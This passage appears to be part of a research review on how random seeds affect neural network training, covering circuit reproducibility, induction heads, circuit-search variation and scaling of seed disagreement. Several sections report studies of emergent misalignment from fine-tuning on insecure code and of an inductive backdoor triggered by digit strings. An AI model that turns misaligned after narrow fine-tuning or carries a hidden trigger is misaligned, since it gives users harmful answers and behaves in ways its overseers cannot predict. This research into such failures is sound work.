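Image models can show the same split. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained models to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. In their best configuration, four of five seeds scored nearly 100% on unfamiliar kinds of objects and the fifth did much worse. In another configuration, two of five did much worse. Their main results are medians over five seeds, which summarize a typical run reasonably well but hide such failures. Judging whether a method is reliable also requires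 the individual scores.

### Fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour elsewhere

Emergent misalignment is one kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour. After fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The fine-tuning data in this example contain only code, so they don't determine how the model should answer other questions.

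Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. They also fine-tuned each model on secure code and compared the two versions on 240 prompts, scoring the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). Insecure code made two models significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one seed. The table shows how much the insecure code lowered the score.

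| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (significant) | 4.42 (significant) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (significant) | 1.21 (significant) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 (significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 (significant) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 (significant) |

A result that is significant with one seed but not the other does not prove that the seeds differ, because the same underlying effect could produce both outcomes. Agreement between two seeds does not prove much either, because if a model became misaligned in half of all runs, two runs would agree half the time.

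The second seed produced the larger effect in all five models. If neither seed tended to produce larger effects, the same seed would still produce the larger effect in all five models about 6% of the time. A possible explanation is that each seed put the training examples in the same order for every model, and one order encouraged misalignment more than the other. Testing this would take more seeds.

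Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models could perform well on the training task before misalignment appeared. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, that checkpoint came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A researcher who stopped both runs at step 20 would probably have found misalignment in only one of them.

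*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) describes a sharper split between seeds. The researchers trained a model to respond to strings of digits by acting as a US president. Two digits in a fixed position gave the president's number, so "57201609" stood for the 16th, Abraham Lincoln. A model could memorize each string or learn what the two digits meant, but only learning their meaning would help with presidents missing from the training data. With some seeds, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data, while with others the model never learned the pattern. The training loss showed no corresponding jump in the successful runs.

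Loss is sometimes more informative. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that models usually became more misaligned as their loss on the narrow task fell. They also fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run with both lower loss and better alignment than another. With enough test questions, the differences they found were small, so loss largely predicted the degree of misalignment. But this experiment covered only one model and dataset, and it varied the schedule rather than the seed. Loss may indicate how far training has progressed but not how much two seeds differ at the same point.

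### Measuring agreement on the right quantity

Researchers should therefore measure seed spread on the quantity their claim is about. A small spread in loss, such as Kim and colleagues found, is little evidence of whether models would agree on a test like HANS. One OOD test also cannot substitute for another. Across D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models, accuracy on HANS correlated only weakly (−0.1 to 0.2) with accuracy on the other difficult tests, so a seed that did well on HANS often did no better than average on the others.

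An overall score can be too broad even when it measures the right kind of behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. The study did not compare seeds, but two seeds could differ in the same way. A claim about deception, for example, therefore needs a measure of deception in each run.

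A small model's training data also affect what its seed spread can show about a large model. A researcher might train the small model on simpler text, find that every seed learns a linear rule, and conclude that the result is reliable. But a large model trained on more varied text could learn the hierarchical rule because of its data rather than its number of parameters. To rule this out, the researcher could retrain the small model with several seeds on a sample of the large model's data.

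## Do the same circuits form in every training run?

Some simple attention heads have formed in every training run that researchers have compared, at about the same point in training but not always in the same layer. More complex behaviour varies more between runs. Two models can follow the same rule using different internal mechanisms, and searching for the circuit behind one behaviour can give different results even within a single trained model. Whether the same circuits form therefore depends on what has to match for two circuits to count as the same.

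### Five ways to match

Trott proposes five features to compare. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by their function, timing and connections even though no two nervous systems are wired identically.

| Feature | What two models would have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A component that does the same job | Both have a head that attends to the previous token |
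| Time of development | The component appears after a similar amount of training | It appears after about 2 billion tokens |
| Position | The component is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | It is halfway through the layers |
| Relation to other parts | The component connects to others in the same way | Its output feeds an induction head in a later layer |
| Place in weight space | The weights or internal activity have a similar geometric arrangement | The heads' weights lie in the same region |

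Trott thinks function is probably the only feature that must match for two circuits to count as the same, because different systems can do the same job in different ways. But the other features show how alike two circuits are, and a match on several of them makes it more likely that the circuits are the same. A mismatch can also be informative. If a head appears earlier in some models than in others, a known property of the models, such as their size, may explain the difference.

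Trott expects a mechanism to recur most reliably if it works directly on tokens, rather than on concepts people brought to the analysis, and if it clearly helps predict the next token. Attending to the previous token meets both conditions.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

To test this, Trott used nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens, in shares that add up to 1. Its score is the average share that goes to the token immediately before:

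R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that head h gives from token i to the one before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the head's score is 0.8. Trott calculated the scores on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

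Models of all four sizes began attending strongly to the previous token around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variance in the highest scores. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 if they differed only in seed and 0.95 if they differed in size.

The seed baseline suggests that size has a small real effect, because models of the same size trained from different seeds agree more closely than the 0.95 correlation between sizes. Without that baseline, the 0.95 could also mean that size hardly matters. Larger models also developed these heads slightly earlier, with a steeper rise and a higher peak, but the approximate time of onset was similar across seeds and sizes.

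The agreement in timing is less precise than the correlations suggest. The correlations are inflated by a rise that all the models share, as with van der Wal and colleagues' probes. The early checkpoints are also far apart, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, so the timing in two seeds could differ by hundreds of steps without the checkpoints showing it.

The shared learning-rate schedule may also explain some of the agreement, since the heads in every model emerge while the rate is still rising. Trott cites several studies in which other specialized circuits also began to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens. In one of these studies, Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, developed at roughly similar times across Pythia sizes.

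Position was much less consistent than timing. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, these heads tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

Trott measured only where the heads attend, not how removing them changes the model's predictions. The results therefore support a match in attention patterns, which is necessary but not sufficient for a match in function.

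### Heads that settle the meaning of a word

*Start Making Sense(s)* found a similar pattern for a more specific behaviour, disambiguating nouns. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The study looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. Across nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

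This does not independently confirm Trott's result, because both studies used the same nine seeds. The deciding word in these sentences also always comes immediately before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would score highly too. When the researchers inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main candidate heads in the original 14-million-parameter model attended mainly to "of" instead of "friendly". The division between layers 3 and 4 may partly reflect the same heads measured twice.

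The study also shows that attention heads in two models can develop at similar times but function differently. Attention to the deciding word rose at a similar time in the 14-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models. In the larger model, some heads kept attending to that word when it was further away and when it was a different part of speech. No head in the smaller model did so in both cases.

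But the researchers did not repeat these harder tests on the other eight or nine small models. Some seeds might produce small models with more general heads, in which case part of the apparent effect of size would come from the choice of seed.

### Induction heads

An induction circuit needs at least two heads, so it can also show whether components connect the same way from run to run. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied such circuits in transformers with two layers of eight heads. Each training sequence contained two labeled images, followed by one of the images again, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to look them up in the sequence rather than memorize them.

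The circuit solves the task in three stages:

1. A previous-token head in layer 1 attends from each label to the image before it and copies information about that image to the label's position.
2. An induction head in layer 2 compares the final image with this copied information and attends to the label whose image matches.
3. The induction head copies that label to the output.

Singh and colleagues repeated their work with five seeds for the starting weights, and their main results held. Changing the seed for the data order made little or no difference. In each case, the circuit's formation could be explained by how the same three parts interact: the layer-1 step, the matching step and the copying step.

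The circuits were more complex than a chain of one head per layer. In the network the researchers examined most closely, three previous-token heads fed several induction heads. The full network was 99.99% accurate. With only its strongest induction head, it was about 98% accurate, and it was about as accurate with only the other seven. Removing any one of those seven had almost no effect, so a researcher who only removed heads one at a time would have concluded that most of the induction heads did nothing.

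Another experiment suggests why the same function can end up in a different head. The researchers trained the network from the same starting weights each time, with only one of the eight layer-2 heads active. Every head learned the task, but some took longer. The head that learned fastest by itself was also the first and strongest to emerge in the full network, so the starting weights seem to give one head a lead. The order in which the remaining heads emerged did not match their individual speeds, so interactions between heads also matter.

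The starting weights also affected where in weight space the circuits formed. Singh and colleagues took layer 1 from a fully trained network, froze it, and trained a new layer 2 on top. The new layer learned much faster when its starting weights came from the same seed as the frozen layer. All the frozen layers did the same job, but each wrote its results along different directions in the network's internal space, so a layer 2 from another seed had to learn which directions to read. The test covered only three seeds, but its result fits the evidence from BERT that a direction found in one model can't be used unchanged in another.

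The training data affected when the circuit formed. More kinds of image delayed it by making the matching step harder to learn, and more labels delayed it by making copying harder. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason. If so, these heads could form at a consistent point in training across seeds of a small model, but at a different point in a large model with a different vocabulary.

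### Comparing whole models and single neurons

All these studies chose a type of head in advance. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) instead tried to compare how whole models are organized. They trained a two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model from four seeds, varying both the starting weights and the data order.

For each of the model's 16 heads, they estimated how small changes to that head's weights affect the prediction of a particular token compared with the model's predictions overall. This gives every token in its context a list of 16 numbers. They then drew a two-dimensional map in which tokens with similar lists lie close together. Head numbers are arbitrary, but renumbering the heads would not change the distances between lists.

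In all four seeds, the same types of token, such as word endings, numbers and repeated sequences, tended to occupy the same parts of the map. Wang and colleagues describe the maps and their development as remarkably similar, with some differences. In the seed they studied in detail, repeated sequences moved away from the other tokens as the induction circuit formed.

The map's long, thin shape is weak evidence by itself, because almost any data with one dominant direction would produce it. At the end of training, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation in that seed's lists, and it mostly reflected how strongly a token was affected on average across all heads. The arrangement of token types along and across the map is more informative.

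Models trained from different seeds have much less in common at the level of single neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts that responded consistently to the same text. The other neurons may still compute the same things, because one model may use several neurons for what another does with one. But a claim about a particular neuron in a small model usually won't hold even for another model of the same size trained from a different seed.

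### One rule, several mechanisms

Models that behave alike may have different circuits. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* examined this in 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets and 79 trained on the question-formation task.

The bracket task allows two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones when reading from left to right. For example, "())(" has two of each, so it passes the counting rule, but it fails the nesting rule because its first three characters contain two closing brackets and only one opening one. The training strings satisfied both rules or neither. The OOD strings all satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule, so a model that followed the nesting rule perfectly would reject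 all of them.

The 270 models covered 18 combinations of settings, varying in number of layers (one to three), heads per layer (two or four), and strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights (three levels). Each combination had 15 models, one for each pairing of five sets of starting weights with three data orders. Models within a combination differ only by seed, but differences across all 270 also reflect the settings, of which depth and weight decay mattered most.

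All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the OOD strings, their answers fell into three clusters, although some models lay between them:

- One group followed the counting rule and accepted nearly every string.
- Another approximately followed the nesting rule. Only three models followed it perfectly.
- A group of 18 models looked only at the first character, accepting strings that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the others.

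The 18 first-character models had one layer and no weight decay, but twelve other one-layer models without weight decay did not end up in that group. The number of heads had no significant effect on OOD accuracy, so the difference probably came from the seed.

None of these 18 models could have used the first-character rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for about a quarter of those strings. The researchers suspect the rule is left over from early in training. A later mechanism overrides it on familiar strings but not on new ones, and weight decay normally removes it. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on familiar data even though only one contains the rule.

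#### Attention patterns that predict the rule

The researchers next looked for signs of the nesting rule in each model's attention on familiar strings. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Some attention heads separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the OOD strings, as the nesting rule requires.

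But about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head. The study cites an earlier theoretical result that a transformer can check brackets even if it spreads its attention evenly over all positions, which helps to explain how these models could work without one.

The heads also came in two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Of the models with a head that tracked violations on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

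Depth and weight decay affect which rule a model learns, so the heads might have predicted the rule only because they reflected these settings. On randomly chosen held-out models, the settings alone predicted the rule better than the heads did. But when the researchers held out a whole combination of depth and weight decay, predictions from the settings fell almost to chance, while those from the heads were still useful. The predictions from the heads ranked a model that followed nesting above one that did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The heads also helped to distinguish between models with the same depth and weight decay.

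The question-formation models are a cleaner test of seeds, because all 79 had the same settings. They fell into two clusters, one for each of the rules that Qin and colleagues had studied. The researchers looked for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary verb, which the hierarchical rule moves to the front. The reported figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with such a head followed the hierarchical rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. Models with the head therefore tended to follow the rule more often, but 22 of the 79 models did not fit this pattern.

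#### Heads that oppose the rule

To find out whether the heads carry out the rule, the researchers replaced the models' attention with equal attention to all available positions.

| Type of head | Models with this head | Effect of equal attention on OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-detecting | More often follow nesting | They follow nesting less |
| Sign-matching | More often follow nesting | They follow nesting more |
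| Main-auxiliary (question formation) | More often follow the hierarchical rule | Almost no change |

The sign-matching heads are the most surprising case. Their presence is evidence that a model follows the nesting rule, but the model follows it better without them. The researchers suggest that these heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or may work properly only on familiar strings.

This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their attention on the OOD strings, but not when they used familiar strings. In that case, removing either type of head tended to lower OOD accuracy. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the OOD ones, so a head's function can change with the data, which may explain the different results.

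Testing on familiar data would have missed most of these effects. Equal attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and the size of a model's change on those strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its change on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings.

For a researcher with one small model, finding a head, predicting behaviour from it and showing that it causes the behaviour are therefore separate results. A head that predicts the rule across many seeds could help check other models of the same kind. But that wouldn't justify telling the engineers of a larger model that strengthening such a head would strengthen the rule.

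### Different circuits in one trained model

The differences described so far are between trained models. Circuit-search methods add their own variation, which can look like a difference between seeds.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a single copy of GPT-2. The model's main task was to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a book to", where the answer is "Alice". The researchers treated the model as a network of about 32,500 connections between components, and searched for small sets of connections that could do the task with the rest switched off.

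The researchers ran the search 20 times from different random starting points. The circuits had 987 connections on average and were almost perfectly accurate. Together they used 6,560 different connections, of which only 20 (0.3%) appeared in every circuit. When the researchers added a penalty for reusing connections, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 connections.

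Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many valid circuits for the same task, rather than one circuit that the search finds unreliably. Their results rule out a unique circuit, but the circuits have more in common than these percentages suggest. If each of the 20 searches had chosen its connections at random, together they would have used about 15,000 different connections, and almost certainly none would have appeared in all 20 circuits. Even the two circuits found with the penalty overlapped about twice as much as two random circuits would.

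The connections they share may also be unusually important. After the researchers removed the first of those two circuits, the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, but its accuracy was only 46%. Either the 96 missing connections, which both circuits share, were essential, or connections outside the second circuit interfered. In a related test, three connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. As with the induction heads, removing these connections one at a time concealed their importance. Removing any one from the full model hardly changed accuracy, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

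Some of the variation comes from the search methods. One method examines heads in order and drops connections that seem unimportant. Chen and colleagues changed only the arbitrary order of heads within each layer and obtained different circuits. Another method gave different circuits when they replaced the names in the sentences. With a third method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 34% when circuits had to reproduce all of the model's output probabilities, but 6% when they only had to get the task right. A researcher could therefore make a circuit look stable or unstable by changing the search's goal.

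Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy for sensitivity to the choice of examples. Their method repeats the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components that it selects in nearly all of them. They prove that the decision to keep or reject a component would then stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples. The number of changes is:

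r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the share of searches that must agree, and p is the probability of leaving out each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one example, with 99.9% confidence. On three language tasks in GPT-2 Small, the method removed 38 to 75% of the connections in the ordinary circuits without lowering accuracy on familiar examples.

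Anani and colleagues' guarantee applies to one trained model and one search method, so it does not show that another method would select the same components or that a model trained from another seed would contain them. But it removes one source of disagreement before researchers compare seeds.

Interpreting the remaining disagreement requires a baseline from repeated searches of the same model. Suppose two searches of one model overlap by 35%, and searches of two models trained from different seeds overlap by 30%. Most of the disagreement would then be present without any retraining. To calculate the second figure, a researcher must also first match the heads of the two models. The previous-token results largely avoid both problems because Trott scored every head directly by what it attended to, instead of searching for a set of connections.

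## Does seed variation shrink as models grow?

Differences between seeds in next-token predictions shrink slowly as models grow, but they make up a growing share of the remaining error. For abilities that a model either learns or fails to learn, variation between seeds can shrink or grow with size. Some runs of a small model may fail to learn an ability that every run of a larger model learns, but it can also happen that only the larger model's runs differ. Variation between seeds at a small size is therefore an unreliable guide to the variation at a large size.

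### Disagreement about the next token

Fehlauer and colleagues followed five PolyPythias seeds at each of the five sizes through training. At each checkpoint they calculated the KL divergence between the seeds' predictions on a sample of 4,662 tokens. Disagreement went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly the same probability, so the seeds agree.
- From step 16 to about 256, the models learn how common each token is, regardless of context, and become more alike.
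- From step 256 to about 2,000, they start to use the context, each in its own way, and their predictions move sharply apart.
- After step 2,000, the predictions slowly become more alike again. This happens faster in larger models. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they began.

The loss fell almost continuously, so models can become less alike while all of them improve. By the end of training, models from different seeds made similar predictions for common words and function words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare words than untrained models did. The five seeds included seed 3, one of the two that failed at 410 million parameters, so successful runs of that size probably agree more than the published average suggests.

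Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, extended such measurements to models with 9.7 billion parameters. They measured how much the loss falls when they combine the predictions of models trained from different seeds. They averaged the models' log probabilities, then converted the averages back to probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The pooled probabilities are about 0.79 and 0.21. Whichever token comes next, the pooled loss is 0.067 lower than the two models' average loss. If the models had agreed, pooling would have changed nothing, so the improvement measures their disagreement.

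The table shows this disagreement on web text from August 2026, adjusted for the number of seeds. DataDecide is a public set of models trained on different datasets, and the ones in the table were trained on C4 (cleaned web text). Delphi is a series of models from the open research project Marin. The last column divides the disagreement by the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a perfect model would avoid.

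| Models | Seeds per size | Parameters | Disagreement (nats per byte) | Share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, smallest | 6 | 14 million | 0.047 | 8.1% |
| Pythia, largest | 8 | 405 million | 0.030 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide, smallest | 3 | 7 million | 0.038 | 5.3% |
| DataDecide, largest | 3 | 1.3 billion | 0.021 | 11.8% |
| Delphi, smallest | 3 | 447 million | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| Delphi, largest | 3 | 9.7 billion | 0.016 | 14.4% |

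The decline roughly follows a power law:

disagreement ∝ N^(−γ)

Disagreement between seeds scales as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.14 and 0.20 in the model families with several seeds. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore reduces disagreement by only 27% to 37%, and halving it requires a model about 30 to 150 times as large.

Disagreement between seeds falls more slowly than the rest of the reducible loss, so its share of the reducible loss (last column) rises. That share depends on an estimate of how predictable text is, and under some plausible estimates it rises only slightly, though disagreement falls regardless of the estimate.

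The power law is limited evidence about retraining for two reasons. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues dropped any Pythia run whose loss was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median, which left eight of the ten runs at the largest size. Their figures therefore cover only runs that met this cutoff and cannot show whether failures become rarer as models grow. The larger Delphi models also trained on 160 billion tokens, compared with 1.2 billion for the smaller ones, so the decline in variation combines the effects of model size and training data.

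Disagreement between seeds was higher on specialized material, such as chess games, folk tunes in text notation and computer-checked proofs, but it still fell as models grew. This is mildly encouraging for out-of-distribution behaviour, but an average over many tokens can hide a disagreement about a single rule, such as which noun a verb agrees with.

### Answers to individual questions

Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT. They divided the error rate on each question into three parts:

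error = bias² + pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance

The bias is the share of runs that answer the question wrongly. If 20% of runs get it wrong, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which add up to the error rate of 0.20. Each pretrained model was fine-tuned several times, so the variance could also be divided between pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

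| BERT size | Bias² | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Share of error due to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 21% |
| Small | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 23% |
| Medium | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 26% |
| Base | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 28% |
| Large | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 31% |

On MNLI, total variance hardly changed from Mini to Large (0.053 to 0.050), while the errors that runs shared fell by almost half. Pretraining seeds mattered less in larger models, and fine-tuning seeds mattered more. Fine-tuning variance also rose with size on the study's two other tasks. Large had less pretraining variance than Base, but the order of the other sizes depended on the task.

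Pretraining variance falls partly because larger models are more accurate, and a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared model sizes using questions that were equally difficult for each size, and on MNLI the larger models still varied less between pretraining seeds.

None of this was visible in overall accuracy, whose standard deviation was 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points at every size.

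### Benchmark scores at seven billion parameters

The most detailed measurements at a larger size are in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024). They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Keeping the order fixed probably left out little of the variation, because in small models trained by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, changing the data order as well as the starting weights raised disagreement by only about 4%.

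| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Mean score | Seed spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 |
| ARC Challenge | Hard science questions | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
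| COPA | Cause and effect | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

The spread is larger on the shorter tests, which suggests that much of it is test-set noise rather than real differences between models. If models trained on two different datasets differed by half a point on HellaSwag, the gap would be well outside the variation between seeds, but even a three-point gap on HumanEval would not be.

Madaan and colleagues trained several seeds at only one size, so their results cannot show a trend. Few researchers repeat large runs. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning web text, used five seeds at 400 million parameters but did not repeat runs at larger sizes, and describes this as common practice.

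Heineman and colleagues tested whether variation between checkpoints, which takes less compute to measure, can substitute for variation between seeds. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks on which these models' scores varied most were also those on which scores varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). They then measured the variation between checkpoints in single runs of models with up to 32 billion parameters.

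Variation fell on some tasks and rose on others. As a percentage of the mean score, variation on HellaSwag was 0.5% at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.3% at 7, 13 and 32 billion. On programming tasks it fell from 10.2% to 2.3% between the smallest and largest models, but on a group of knowledge tasks it rose from 0.8% to 5.6%. Dividing by the score can itself produce a decline, because the same variation is a smaller percentage of a higher score. The link between variation across checkpoints and variation across seeds was found in models with 1 billion parameters, and nobody has checked that it holds at 32 billion.

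Two studies of "pre-pretraining", a short first phase of training on artificial strings such as nested brackets, suggest that seed variation depends as much on the experiment as on model size. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found high variance across three identical runs in both its smallest models (154 million parameters) and larger ones. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that the benefit at 3 billion parameters had the same direction and roughly the same size across three seeds.

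### A sudden jump from a gradual change

Average scores usually improve smoothly as models grow, but some abilities, called emergent abilities, seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. Some researchers think a model needs a certain size to learn them, while others attribute the jumps to how researchers score the answers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose that the jumps may instead occur because results at a given size are bimodal across seeds, with the share of successful runs rising gradually as models grow.

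For their main test, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The models wrote the last digit first, as people do when adding by hand, and the data included hints that marked each digit's position. The researchers varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately, and trained 200 seeds at every size.

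At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one. Average accuracy across all runs rose more smoothly, as did the share of runs above 20% and the average accuracy of those runs.

Suppose failed runs always score 0%, successful runs always score 90%, and only the share of successful runs changes with model size.

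| Model | Successful runs | Most common score | Mean score | Seed spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 30% | 0% | 27% | 41 |
| B | 45% | 0% | 41% | 45 |
| C | 60% | 90% | 54% | 44 |
| D (largest) | 90% | 90% | 81% | 27 |

The most common score rises by 90 points between models B and C, although the share of successful runs rises by only 15 points. The spread across seeds increases with model size and then decreases, because it is largest when half the runs succeed.

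A researcher who trains B and C once each has a 33% chance of seeing B fail and C succeed, which would look like an ability emerging at size C. The reverse has an 18% chance and would look like a loss of ability. In the remaining 49% of cases, both runs fail or both succeed.

Using the same seed number at both sizes does not make the two runs a matched pair. Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy against model size separately for each seed number. Some curves rose steadily and others jumped, even though the training recipe was the same.

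### Is the split an effect of the scoring?

Requiring every digit to be right can make steady progress look sudden. If a model gets each of 40 digits right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all 40 right only 1.5% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets all 40 right 13% of the time, and at 99%, 67% of the time. The same effect could in principle turn small differences between seeds into two apparent clusters.

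Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure. For each sum, they took the model's highest loss on any token, then averaged these losses over all the sums. A small change in the model's probabilities changes this measure only slightly, so no cutoff can split similar models into separate groups.

The runs still formed two clusters. Failed models gave at least one correct digit a very low probability, while successful models gave every correct digit a fairly high probability. Using the worst loss rather than the average emphasizes single mistakes, but this suits addition, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. On a second task, counting, the failed runs were more spread out under the continuous measure, but they still formed a visibly separate group where failures were common.

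To test for more than one cluster, Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test in their later experiments with language models. Let F(x) be the share of runs with a result of x or lower. The test compares F with every distribution G that has a single peak:

dip = the smallest value, over all G, of the largest gap between F(x) and G(x)

The dip is near zero when a single-peaked curve fits the results closely. For two very tight clusters, it equals half the share of runs in the smaller cluster, so an even split gives 0.25. The p-value is usually the chance of getting a dip at least this large from the same number of results drawn uniformly at random from a range.

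The dip test is poor at detecting rare outcomes. If 5% of runs fail, the dip is about 0.025, but 80 evenly spread results typically give a dip of about 0.03 by chance. A researcher could therefore run 80 seeds and find no significant evidence of two clusters, even though the recipe fails 5% of the time.

### A split that disappears in a larger language model

Pretraining a language model 80 times is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. For each random seed, they randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

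With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce a valid answer letter. With 10%, the models split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or higher.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at about the guessing level or above with every seed when the mixture contained 10% MMLU questions. The variation that split the smaller model's runs into two groups at this mixture had disappeared in the larger model. A researcher who had seen only the small model's failures would have been wrong to expect the large one to fail.

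However, the larger model's runs still split into clusters when the mixture contained a smaller share of MMLU questions. Increasing the model's size had moved the split to a different mixture, much as adding more MMLU questions did for the smaller model.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss instead of accuracy. For the smaller model at 10%, the dip test gave p < 0.001. The loss also showed groups among the low-scoring models that were not visible in accuracy. The loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth peak across the same number of seeds, so a researcher who monitored only that loss would have missed the split.

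Several features of the experiment make the comparison between sizes less secure:

- All the runs at one size share most of their pretrained weights. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that copies of a small model that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent runs. The Qwen runs may likewise vary less than separately pretrained models would, although replacing two layers adds variation that ordinary copies lack.
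- There is only one pretrained model of each size, so the difference between the two sizes could partly reflect the quirks of those two models.
- The larger model passed through the training data five times, compared with twice for the smaller one. Some of its reliability may come from longer training.
- The runs relearned an ability that the original model already had. Learning it for the first time could vary more or less.

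The paper's main text gives 80 runs per condition, but its appendix mentions only 20 per mixture for the larger model. If no runs failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would extend up to about 4.5% with 80 runs and about 17% with 20.

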